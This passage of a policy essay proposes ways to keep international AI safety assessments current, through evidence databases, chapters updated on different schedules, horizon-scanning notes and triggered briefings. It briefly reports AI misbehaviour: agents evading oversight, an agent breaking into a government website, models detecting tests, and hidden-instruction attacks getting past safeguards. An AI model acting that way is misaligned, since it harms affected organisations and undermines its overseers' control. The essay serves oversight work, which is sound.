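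Countries differ in how much they use AI and how much risk they will accept, which is one reason to leave the analysis to them. Two governments could look at the same data on AI in hospitals and reasonably reach different conclusions. A hub might also be easier to negotiate, since governments would have to agree only on what to collect. But they would still be judging which risks matter, for example if they chose to count deepfake scams but not attempts by AI agents to evade oversight.

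Most countries lack the experts to interpret what a hub contains, as the UN Panel has observed, and this is the main problem with a hub on its own. An earlier article from the Carnegie Council (2023) proposed a Global AI Observatory that would supply analysis as well as facts, which seems more useful for these countries.

### Whether a database would save authors time

Someone still has to decide whether 26 break-ins in a simulation mean that real companies are in danger, because a database without conclusions is not an assessment. Supporters of a standing evidence base can accept this and still argue that the database would make every later report quicker to draft.

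Some evidence supports the reply. Batzner and colleagues note that large comparisons of test results can require weeks of data preparation before any research begins. Other researchers have already used the group's store to study how quickly models max out benchmarks. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracked how coverage shifted among them. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 recorded incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed in filings to the US securities regulator. In each case the researchers could start from an existing collection. But these papers mostly describe what the databases contain, which is easier than judging how serious a risk is.

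A database would also save time in the search, which has little effect on how old the evidence is at publication. The AI Safety Report's search is over by its evidence cut-off, and a database would do little to shorten the review, editing and production that follow. Medical reviews show a similar delay after the search. The median time from search to publication was 152 days for Cochrane's Covid reviews, and 10 of the 32 versions with known dates spent more than six months with the editors.

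The benefit therefore depends on how many reports use the same base. Suppose five full-time staff maintain it, or 60 months of work a year, and it saves six months of work on each report. It would then have to support ten reports a year to save as much work as it requires. The AI Safety Report and the UN Panel had published four between them by early December 2026, counting thematic briefs. These staffing figures are assumptions, and the calculation ignores the value of catching an outdated conclusion early. Even so, it suggests that the bodies should share a base rather than each build their own, and one that national AI institutes and ministries also used would be much easier to justify.

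### Staff, money and company data

The amount of work is hard to predict. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study of pilot living reviews in which authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month. The weekly search by Heron and colleagues allows a rough estimate for a larger project. If an evidence base covered ten questions, each with 100 to 200 new records a week, and two people each spent a minute on every record, sorting would take about 33 to 67 hours a week. That is one or two full-time jobs, not counting the time needed to read the studies properly.

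AI could do much of the sorting. In one test that Natarajan and colleagues describe, GPT-4o kept every study that human reviewers eventually included, and simulations suggested that it would cut the workload by 65% to 85%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger. Writing and publishing the updates has received much less attention. A survey of 24 studies found 34 AI or partly automated tools for living reviews, but only one helped with that stage. People would have to check the confidence ratings, particularly if an AI model were rating evidence about its own developer.

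Paying for permanent staff may be harder than finding enough hours for the work. When grants ended, some Cochrane authors used their institutions' money, and others retired their reviews. Batzner and colleagues describe test records as a public good that everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. They estimate that repeating the tests in their store would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on the models used, and consider the low end unrealistic. Their project depends on contributors, who can earn co-authorship. A private foundation supports the OECD's monitor.

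A funder should therefore expect to pay for staff posts over several years and should agree in advance on how the project would end. The reporting checklist for living reviews, *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, asks authors to state any plan for retiring a review and lists possible reasons, such as conclusive evidence or a lack of resources. An evidence base on AI could plan for this separately for each question, so that staff could stop updating one without abandoning the rest.

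Even a well-funded team could not record what companies do not disclose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing incident databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily. Laws are starting to require more disclosure. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a draft of the accompanying code of practice also asked for the chain of events and an analysis of the causes. According to an entry in the OECD's monitor, Australia also plans to require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website.

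Several proposals call for governments to gather evidence on more than incidents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study risks, and sets out 15 goals for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends mechanisms that "actively and frequently generate evidence". Both approaches would produce findings that a standing evidence base could use.

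However, reports to a regulator are not automatically public, and some contain security details or trade secrets that should stay private. One compromise would be to publish a short record naming the claim, the date and the authority that had seen the evidence, while keeping the details confidential. Readers could not check such a record themselves, so it should get a lower confidence rating than an open study. But whoever writes the next report would at least know that the evidence existed and whom to ask for it.

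## Chapters and briefs updated on different schedules

A standing evidence base can show authors which conclusions to revisit, but they still have to decide when to publish new text. In a modular assessment, each part can follow its own schedule. Reissuing the whole report every few months would also keep it current, but reviewers would spend much of their time on chapters where little had changed. Several groups proposed modular assessments before governments created the UN Panel, and the AI Safety Report's team tried a small version in 2025.

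### Plans for the UN Panel

The UN formed its High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to recommend how countries should jointly govern AI. In an interim report that year, the body suggested an expert organisation, similar to the IPCC, that would work on a six-month cycle, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), replaced this cycle with three products. A scientific panel would write an annual report "surveying AI-related capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties", including where scientists agreed and where more research was needed. It would also write "quarterly thematic research digests" on how AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for health, education, poverty and other areas. It would issue "ad hoc reports on emerging issues", particularly new risks and serious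 gaps in governance.

The digests were the only product due more than once a year, and they covered benefits. A new risk would have to wait for the annual report unless the panel decided to write an ad hoc one. The Advisory Body wanted the digests to focus on areas of public interest that others might neglect, so it seems to have chosen their subject by need rather than by how fast the evidence changes. It also expected a lot from the panel's 30 to 50 unpaid members, who would meet in person perhaps twice a year and have support from UN staff.

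Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, set out the Oxford Martin plan in much more detail. They proposed four working groups, each with 15 to 20 experts and an institution that would provide continuity when members left:

| Working group | Main subjects | Suggested institution |
|---|---|---|
| AI Capabilities and Risks | What advanced systems can do, malicious use, malfunctions, loss of control | UK AI Security Institute |
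| AI Impacts | Changes to the economy and society, including jobs, climate and privacy | UNESCO |
| AI Accessibility | Adoption, training, and what countries need in order to use AI | UN Development Programme |
| AI and the SDGs | Applications such as vaccine development and irrigation | International Telecommunication Union |

Each of the four working groups would meet every two weeks and publish a report on its subject, followed six months later by an update. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people, meeting monthly, would start drafting the annual report as soon as the four groups' reports came out. Each group's chair would sit on the committee, and committee members without a working group could do most of the work of combining the four reports. When the updates arrived, the committee would add the new findings to its draft. Separate councils for industry and civil society would meet at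 least three times a year and comment on the draft. A council of 40 governments would then vote on it.

Starting the annual report from published drafts saves time because the committee can settle the structure before the last findings arrive. Ad hoc reports would follow a shorter cycle. The governments' council or the Expert Committee could ask for one, but the chair of the working group would decide whether to write it.

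In a full year, this plan would produce eight working group documents and one annual report, plus any ad hoc reports. It would need roughly 75 to 100 people, about twice the size of the panel that the UN later created. Morse and colleagues recommended outside experts for the working groups because the committee's members might not manage all the writing in a single year. They also warned that the workload could drive some experts to leave early.

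A less obvious weakness is that all four groups would follow the same six-month schedule. The AI Impacts group would report on climate as often as the AI Capabilities and Risks group reported on new models, although the evidence on climate probably changes far more slowly. The plan is modular and rolling, but it does not use the main advantage of modules, which is that each can be updated on its own schedule.

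The AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden proposed a wider range of intervals. Its *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) listed seven products, including quarterly reports on good practice, studies of subjects such as bias and misinformation every one to two years, and forecasts of AI's benefits every two to three years. The submission did not explain why good practice needed attention four times a year and bias at most once. It assigned all seven products to a panel of 35 to 50 experts with a small secretariat.

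| Interval | Advisory Body | Morse and colleagues | Dignum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Digests on AI and the SDGs | None | Reports on good practice |
| Six months | None | Working group reports and updates | None |
| One year | Annual report | Annual report | Annual report |
| Longer | None | None | Thematic studies, forecasts of benefits |
| No fixed interval | Ad hoc reports | Ad hoc reports | Rapid briefings, policy briefs, safety audits |

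Governments kept only the annual report and the products with no fixed schedule. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also provides for twice-yearly updates, but these cover the Panel's work, give governments a chance to comment on it, and need not contain new evidence.

Because the thematic briefs have no schedule, the Panel can write about whatever seems urgent, but nobody can hold it to a timetable. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* says that the Panel will update the July 2026 report progressively throughout the year. A ministry waiting for new evidence on a particular subject cannot tell from this when that evidence will come.

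### The two Key Updates

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* team published its first Key Update on 15 October 2025 and its second on 25 November. In the foreword to the first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Important changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks, and the team had finalised the January edition's content in late 2024.

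The first Key Update covered capabilities and their consequences for selected risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, jobs and human oversight of AI. It reported that the best systems could solve over 60% of a set of real software engineering problems, up from about 40% in late 2024. The second covered safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). It reported that attackers who hid instructions in a model's input still got past its safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than double the number a year earlier.

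Each Key Update was about a tenth as long as the 2026 edition, counting references. The first had roughly 20 pages of main text and listed 18 writers besides Bengio, and the second listed 13. *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025) mentions more than 100 experts, but that figure covers the whole project.

The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both Key Updates, as it did on the full edition, and both list the project's senior advisers. The number of outsiders who read the drafts is less clear. The first Key Update acknowledges comments from five people and the second from three, while the 2026 edition lists dozens of organisations as reviewers. However, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) lists four Australian organisations as contributors, so the review may have been broader than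 the acknowledgements suggest.

The shorter format does not seem to have reduced production time much. The first Key Update gives the top score on Humanity's Last Exam as of August 2025, two months before publication, and the full 2026 edition was about as quick. If feedback from 30 countries takes several weeks regardless of length, shortening a report will reduce its production time by a smaller proportion than its page count.

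Everyone who wrote the Key Updates also worked on the 2026 edition, two of them as advisers to the chair. The team was already collecting evidence for the full edition when it wrote the updates, so they probably took much less work to produce. This may also explain why no more updates followed once the edition was out. The trial therefore shows that a team can publish parts of its next report early, but it provides little evidence about whether the same people could keep chapters current all year.

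Most of the key developments listed at the start of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already appeared in one of the Key Updates. They include gold-medal results in a mathematics olympiad, extra safeguards against biological misuse, models that detect when someone is testing them, and the 12 companies' frameworks. The team left society's ability to withstand AI-related harm out of the second Key Update and covered it in the full edition instead.

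Some details changed between publications. The first Key Update reported that an AI system had found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities in a hacking competition, which the organisers had planted. The 2026 edition's executive summary gives the same percentage but describes the vulnerabilities as present in real software. Someone who read only the summary might think the system had found previously unknown flaws. Reusing text from a module saves work, but writers still need to check the shortened version.

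The timing of the updates also reduced their benefit. The first Key Update came eight and a half months after the end of January 2025 and less than four months before the next full edition. Assuming a constant production time of two months, the formula for uneven gaps gives an average age of 5.5 months for the evidence on capabilities, compared with 8.1 months without an update. The average for safeguards was 6.2 months. The 5.5-month and 6.2-month averages apply only to people who read the updates. In early December 2026, readers of the latest edition are relying on evidence at least a year old.

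### A sample timetable

None of the three plans for the UN Panel explains how to choose an interval. Two considerations seem most important: how often new evidence would change a chapter's conclusions, and how much harm would result if readers learned of the change late. A simple model combines them. Suppose that:

- one update of a chapter costs *c*, mostly in experts' time
- *f* findings a month are important enough to change the chapter's conclusions
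- each month that readers go without such a finding costs *h*

If each update costs *c*, updating every *T* months costs *c/T* a month. A new finding waits *T/2* months on average for the next update. If *f* findings arrive each month and each month of delay costs *h* per finding, delay costs *f × h × T/2* a month. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which gives *T = √(2c/(f × h))*. Production time adds the same delay whatever the interval, so it does not affect the best choice of *T*.

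Nobody can put a reliable price on *h*, but comparisons between subjects are enough. If once a year is about right for a chapter on jobs, the interval for another chapter that costs as much to update is 12 months divided by the square root of its *f × h*, measured relative to jobs. The scores in this table are illustrative judgements:

| Subject | Rate of important findings (jobs = 1) | Cost of a month's delay (jobs = 1) | Interval |
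|---|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | 8 | 2 | 3 months |
| Cyber misuse | 4 | 4 | 3 months |
| Safeguards | 4 | 1 | 6 months |
| Biological misuse | 1 | 4 | 6 months |
| Jobs and wages | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| Environmental effects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 months |

Capabilities get the highest score for new findings because test results can become outdated within months. Delay does more harm in the case of cyber misuse. In their October 2025 article, Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which the best models' success at exploiting known software flaws on the first attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Defenders sometimes have only days to fix a flaw once it becomes public, so a government with an outdated view of what attackers can do may set the wrong deadlines for repairs.

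Updates on safeguards and biological misuse have the same interval for opposite reasons. Companies and attackers keep changing their methods, but the engineers who build safeguards respond without waiting for an international report. The evidence on biological weapons changes less often, partly because few studies test realistic attackers. But a government that learned too late that AI could help a novice build such a weapon might not be able to undo the damage.

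The labour evidence changed little between the two publications. In October 2025, the first Key Update found that overall figures for jobs and wages had barely moved. Four months later, the 2026 edition still found no effect on total employment, although it reported signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. Stronger signs could justify a shorter interval. The low scores for environmental effects are based on the assumptions that companies and statistical offices mostly publish energy and water figures once a year, and that a few months' delay rarely changes decisions about infrastructure that lasts decades.

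A body could publish a synthesis edition every February, which would join the current chapters into a complete report. It would then update the chapters on capabilities and cyber misuse in May, August and November, and those on safeguards and biological misuse in August. The February edition would cover jobs every year and include a full reassessment of the environment every second year, with a shorter check in the years between.

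This schedule requires eight updates a year, as many documents as the working groups produce in the plan by Morse and colleagues. If each had 20 pages of main text, the authors would write 160 pages on top of the synthesis edition, about as many as the 2026 edition has before its references. The updates would have to be much shorter, or the body would need many more writers and reviewers.

A body with less money could double every interval between updates. The capabilities and cyber misuse chapters would each get one update between yearly editions, and the other chapters would be updated only in February. That makes two short reports a year, as many as the AI Safety Report's team published in 2025, but both would come out in August instead of late in the year. The evidence in those two chapters would be about five months old on average, compared with 3.5 months for quarterly updates, so the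 cheaper schedule achieves most of the improvement over a yearly report.

The scores need not be precise. If *f × h* is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two, and the total cost in this model is only 25% above the minimum. Bigger errors could come from the model's assumptions, such as that each month of delay is equally harmful, when some findings can safely be missed for a year and others are dangerous to miss for a week.

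### Who sets the intervals

Governments could write the intervals into a body's mandate, as the Advisory Body suggested with its quarterly digests. This would make the schedule predictable and help to justify a budget for it. But the UN agreed in principle to create its Panel in September 2024 and didn't settle the terms until August 2025. If changing a chapter from yearly to quarterly required another negotiation, the evidence could change several times before diplomats finished.

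Leaving the decision to each chapter's authors has the opposite problem. They know their subject best, but they have reasons to exaggerate its urgency, since a chapter that appears four times a year attracts more attention and probably more funding. Some might prefer a longer interval because they are busy. The ad hoc reports that Morse and colleagues proposed carry a similar risk, because one chair would decide whether a subject deserved a report.

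It would probably be better for the mandate to set a maximum interval between updates for every subject, such as two years, and let the body choose shorter ones. A small group whose members write none of the chapters would review the intervals once a year. The Scientific Advisory Board that Dignum and colleagues proposed for oversight and peer review could do this.

That group could start with a simple rule. If two updates in a row left all of a chapter's conclusions unchanged, the group would double the interval between updates. If an update overturned a conclusion that had been out of date for more than half the interval, the group would halve the interval. A standing evidence base would supply the dates needed to apply the rule. To stop authors from making small changes just to keep their place in the schedule, the group should also judge whether a change would matter to a policymaker.

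Intervals between updates also have to account for when officials are paying attention. The UN Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders were gathering for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, according to the United Nations. Moving an update by a few weeks to reach such an audience does little harm, but holding a finished cyber chapter for five months until the next summit would defeat the purpose of updating it separately.

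### Whether frequent chapters crowd out slower harms

One objection to updating chapters on fast-changing risks more often is that officials and journalists will mostly hear about those risks. Four reports a year on AI capabilities create four occasions for headlines and meetings, compared with one every two years for a chapter on the environment. People could start to treat how often a chapter is updated as a measure of its importance, even though the schedule partly reflects how often researchers publish new data.

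The AI Safety Report's first Key Update covered only areas where "especially significant changes have occurred", a criterion that excludes steady harms, however serious. The narrower scope of the report's 2026 edition also excludes environmental impacts. The UN Panel's preliminary report covered seven areas, including the economy, the environment and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But neither of the Panel's first two thematic briefs was about the environment.

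These choices do not prove that frequent updates caused the neglect. The AI Safety Report narrowed its scope for the whole edition, and a yearly report can also give too little space to a slow harm. The first Key Update even included a section on jobs. Its main finding, that little had changed, was useful to a labour ministry deciding whether it needed emergency measures.

The rate of new findings depends on research funding. A subject with few studies will get a low *f* in the model and therefore a long interval between updates. Governments then hear about it less, and may fund even less research on it. The low score for environmental effects could reflect missing data from companies as much as a slow-moving problem. Delay can also be more harmful than it first seems if the harm builds up, because each month of inaction adds to damage that is difficult to reverse.

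The Advisory Body's quarterly digests suggest one remedy, which is to reserve some frequent publications for subjects that others neglect. A body could devote one update a year to a slow-moving harm, even without an important new finding, and use it to explain which data are missing and who could collect them. This update should have its own launch and a briefing for officials, as the fast chapters do. It could be added to the sample timetable as a ninth update, or replace the November update on capabilities, which comes only three months before the full edition.

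## Short notes on possible future risks

A horizon-scanning note describes, in about a page, a new risk for which there is still little evidence. Even a frequently updated chapter can only report what researchers have already studied, and a government that first hears of a risk once good evidence exists may have little time left to prepare.

*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for significant threats and opportunities, usually some years away, that people in a field do not yet recognise well. An assessment, by contrast, weighs existing evidence. A forecast gives the probability of a stated event, and scenarios describe several possible futures without probabilities.

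The possibility that AI will speed up AI research illustrates the difference. In one test, AI agents did better than people on two-hour research engineering tasks but worse on eight-hour ones. If agents become good enough at this work, companies could use them to build better agents, which could accelerate progress. The first three rows of this table draw on the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, and the last row is invented.

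| Approach | What it would tell a government |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Agents win at two-hour tasks and lose at eight-hour ones. The evidence that they speed up research as a whole is mixed. |
| Forecast | The median AI forecasting expert sees a 20% chance that six years of progress will fit into two. For superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, the figure is 8%. |
| Scenario | By 2030, AI systems match human remote workers, partly because AI coding assistants helped to develop them. |
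| Horizon-scanning note | Agents have started to beat people at short research tasks. If they also win at eight-hour tasks, progress may outpace safety testing. Look again in six months. |

The sign would have made a good short note when the test results were new. Most people who work on AI policy have probably heard of the idea by now, so it belongs in a regular chapter.

### Scenarios in the 2026 AI Safety Report

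The 2026 edition includes four OECD scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems can do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help. If it slows, they become useful assistants. If it continues at the recent pace, they complete many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work in general. Bengio and colleagues treat all four as plausible and give each a historical parallel, such as the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

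A ministry can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in all four futures, without deciding which is most likely. But scenarios go out of date like other evidence. In the stalled scenario, gains run into fundamental limits after 2025, yet by November 2026 METR had found public models with time horizons of up to 27 hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario assumes. The edition recommends watching indicators such as tests on real-world tasks, but it does not specify which results would rule a scenario out.

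### How well experts have forecast AI progress

Forecasts are easier to check. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts he checked, including two of his own:

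| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
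| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The median date the AI researchers predicted for the maths problem was 28 years too late.

The misses may have a common cause. Todd says he often placed his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it. If others did the same, one wrong assumption could explain many of the misses in the table. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

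Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable picture of forecasters' accuracy. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch described most of the other forecasts as close, including the one for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. But a later correction to the OSWorld score increased that forecast's error from about 6 percentage points to almost 13.

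Forecasts seem to depend heavily on the choice of panel. Epoch's respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, one of the more bullish members of a different panel, expected 32% a year later. Older surveys have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions of 352 AI scientists six years later and judged them "just right" overall. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

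If a body waits until its experts expect a dangerous capability soon, it will often publish too late. It should publish notes on capabilities early and review them often. There is less reason to hurry notes on economic effects, because most forecasters were roughly right about those.

### How a scan works

Conservation scientists, led by William Sutherland at Cambridge, have run horizon scans every year since 2009. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, trace the idea partly to 2006, when President George Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, although they could probably have foreseen the issue.

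In the latest scan, 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues, two to five each (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*). The organisers removed six that were out of scope and merged duplicates, which left 88.

Each panellist then privately scored every issue from 1 to 1000 for its novelty and its potential impact over the next five to ten years. The organisers sent out the list in three different orders, so that tired panellists would not all rush through the same issues. They also asked panellists which issues they had already heard of. Three issues were each familiar to more than 55% of the panel and counted as too well known, though the panel kept one of them. After this round, 35 issues remained.

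Before a workshop in September 2025, each panellist looked into four or five issues that other people had submitted. The panel discussed the issues one at a time and rescored each one immediately afterwards. The 15 issues with the best median ranks went into the published article. The organisers use medians because one enthusiast's extreme score can pull up an average but barely affects a median.

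*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller scan that took more steps to limit the influence of seniority and group pressure. Its 14 experts cut 51 issues to ten. The organisers secretly assigned two "cynics" to criticise each issue, and its proposer, whose identity also stayed secret, did not speak first. Anonymity makes members less likely to defer to senior colleagues, and private scoring before and after the meeting reduces groupthink.

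The method is cheap. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000, which would be about £350 per person for a panel of 26, too little to cover their time. Finding the right people is harder, and the organisers particularly struggled to recruit members who understood a wide range of new technologies. An AI panel would have plenty of technologists but might lack people who know how hospitals, banks or armies work.

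AI has also made it easy to produce plausible submissions. Panellists in the 2026 scan used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. The organisers discovered this and gave both issues extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. An open call for AI risks could attract far more such submissions, so its organisers should ask for a source they can check.

### What became of the topics

In 2019, Sutherland's group reviewed the 15 topics from its first scan, using scientific papers and news coverage. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, found that:

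- five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had gained widespread attention and effects
- six had had moderate effects
- one had had little effect
- three had not emerged

Eleven of the 15 had therefore become at least moderately important. Some were obscure when the panel chose them. In a survey of 12 conservation organisations soon after the first scan, only 23% of the representatives had heard of microplastic pollution. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* credits the conservation scans with identifying microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public took notice.

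This is a good record, but the organisers were reviewing their own work, and they measured success partly by how much people wrote about a topic. The figures also leave out important issues that the panel missed, and there is no comparison with the issues it rejected. If the rejected issues became just as important, the scoring added little. An AI body could test its own scoring by keeping its rejected issues and reviewing them alongside the published ones.

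Broad topics are especially hard to review. The 2016 scan included artificial superintelligence, and Sutherland and colleagues list it as an issue that has developed rapidly. But their evidence is that conservationists now use AI for tasks such as identifying species and analysing recordings, which do not require superintelligence. A more specific topic would have made it easier to tell whether the panel was right.

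An issue can also fail to emerge because people acted on it. The 2016 scan warned that melting ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing, and an international agreement has prevented this since 2021. The organisers cannot tell whether their scan made any difference. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that the aim is preparedness rather than accuracy, but a body that runs scans still needs some way to measure their accuracy to know whether they are worth reading.

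### Scans that cover AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and see feedback between rounds. It involved 272 experts, more than ten times as many as Sutherland's panel. A group that large can rank known risks from many points of view, but it could not discuss 35 unfamiliar issues together in a day. An international body could use a small panel to find new risks and a large one to rank them once they are better known.

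The conservation scans also identified some issues involving AI. Of the South African panel's ten issues, one was AI tools that misidentify species and another was untrained people using language models to write environmental assessments. For the second, Seymour and colleagues cite a test on medical literature reviews in which ChatGPT 4 inserted made-up information into 28.6% of results and Bard into 91.4%. Developers have long since replaced both systems. The concern about untrained users may still be valid, but an updated note would need a new test to support it.

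### What a note should contain

A note should describe the sign that prompted it, explain why that sign may matter, and list what would confirm or refute the concern. A trial with the 15 topics from the first conservation scan shows how this could work. In *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, Sutherland, Allison and colleagues asked the 12 conservation organisations to rate each topic's impact and urgency and to name developments that would raise their ratings. Butterfly Conservation, for example, would take synthetic meat more seriously if production costs fell substantially. After the organisations saw one another's ratings, expectations of action rose substantially for eight of the 15 topics.

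The trial's questions covered only developments that would raise a rating. A body that copied this approach would find it easier to increase its concern about a risk than to drop it, so each note also needs a line on what would refute the concern.

The sample note below covers a risk from the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which forecasts that a US regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal stock move on correlated orders from retail investors' AI agents. The publishers will grade the forecast in 2027. The risk is a suitable subject because few of the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository cover risks from interactions between AI systems. The note's entries are invented.

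| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Horizon-scanning note. The evidence is thin, and this is not a finding. |
| Signal | More brokers let customers' AI agents place orders, and many of the agents run on the same few models. |
| Why it may matter | Agents that react to news in the same way could all sell at once and cause a sudden fall in prices. |
| What would confirm it | A regulator traces an abnormal price move to agents' orders. |
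| What would refute it | Trading records show that agents' orders are no more alike than those of human customers. |
| Who should watch | Financial regulators |
| Expiry date | 12 months after publication |

A forecast would give only the probability of the event. The note also lists the records for a regulator to collect, and it could be useful even if no crash happens in 2027. The "confirm" line could later serve as the trigger for a full briefing.

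If researchers can measure a capability, its growth rate can help set the note's expiry date. If the measure is now *x*, doubles every *d* months and would become worrying at *y*, it will reach *y* in *d × log₂(y/x)* months. Suppose a note concerns AI agents that can do a month of research work, about 167 working hours. In the 2026 AI Safety Report, forecasters gave an 18% chance of a sharp speed-up in AI progress if AI systems outperformed people on month-long research projects. Starting from METR's 27 hours, 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away. That takes about nine months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and 18 months if it is the older figure of seven months.

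The estimate is rough, partly because METR's software tasks are tidier than research. But forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, so it is safer to plan around the faster rate. An expiry date six months away would leave time to act before the threshold is reached.

The note should lapse on its expiry date unless the panel renews it. The panel could also make it part of a chapter if the evidence has grown, or retire it and publish the reason.

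### Official weight for speculation

Critics could object that a note from the UN Panel would carry the UN's name however it was labelled, and that newspapers would report a possibility as a warning. Governments might then spend money on a danger that never appears, or lose trust in the Panel's better-supported findings.

Labels and expiry dates reduce this risk, but both can fail. A label could disappear when someone summarises a note, just as the AI Safety Report's executive summary left out the detail about planted software flaws. Expiry dates work only if someone enforces them, and living medical reviews have often lapsed without notice to readers. The website should therefore mark a note as expired automatically, and the warning should be part of the note's first sentence, where anyone who quotes it will see it.

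The label could also include the panel's track record. For the first conservation scan, it might read "about a quarter of past topics had little effect or did not emerge", since this was true of four of its 15 topics. An AI panel would have no record of its own for the first few years, and it should not use the conservation figure in its place, because AI risks may not develop as conservation issues do.

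Some notes could do harm even if they are labelled perfectly. For example, a detailed description of a new way to misuse AI might help someone carry it out. The 2026 conservation panel dropped one issue because it raised ethical concerns, and an AI body would need a similar check before publication. The body could send the sensitive details to governments privately and publish only the general concern.

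Short expiry dates also cause problems, because some risks develop slowly. If microplastics took about six years to reach public attention, a panel whose notes expired after one year would have had to renew its note on them five times, probably with little new evidence each time, and members might have given up on it in the third year. A note on a slow-moving risk should therefore get a later expiry date from the start, and the panel should check briefly each year for evidence that would confirm or refute the risk.

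## Briefings set off by an event or a threshold

A horizon-scanning note lists events that would confirm a concern. When one of them happens, or something nobody foresaw, the next scheduled update may be months away. A triggered briefing can cover the event without waiting for that update.

### The parts of a trigger rule

A trigger rule specifies what staff watch, what counts as crossing the threshold, who decides whether it has been crossed, how soon the briefing must appear, and how good the evidence must be. This table gives two invented rules, one for incidents and one for a measured capability.

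| Part | Incident rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| What staff watch | Reports from companies, regulators and the press | One published test of how well AI agents attack simulated company networks |
| Threshold | An AI system enters another organisation's systems without permission | Two independent testers find that a model breaks into more than half the networks |
| Who decides | Three panel members who do not work for AI companies | Staff, who have no discretion |
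| Deadline | A decision within 7 days and a briefing 30 days later | A briefing 45 days after the second result |
| Standard of evidence | At least one account from outside the company involved | Published methods and the exact model version |

A briefing's deadline can conflict with its standard of evidence. If the only account of an incident comes from the company responsible, the writers must either miss the deadline or lower the standard. A rule can avoid this by setting a short deadline for a note on what is known so far and a longer one for the full briefing, with the longer deadline starting only when an outside account exists.

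Capability rules have a different problem, measurement error. ErnestScribbler's check of METR's time horizons found that a systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size would set off a trigger about four months early or late. A body that could not accept a late warning could divide its threshold by 2.3. The trigger would then go off on time if the measured horizons were 2.3 times too low, but almost nine months early if they were 2.3 times too high.

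### Rules in force elsewhere

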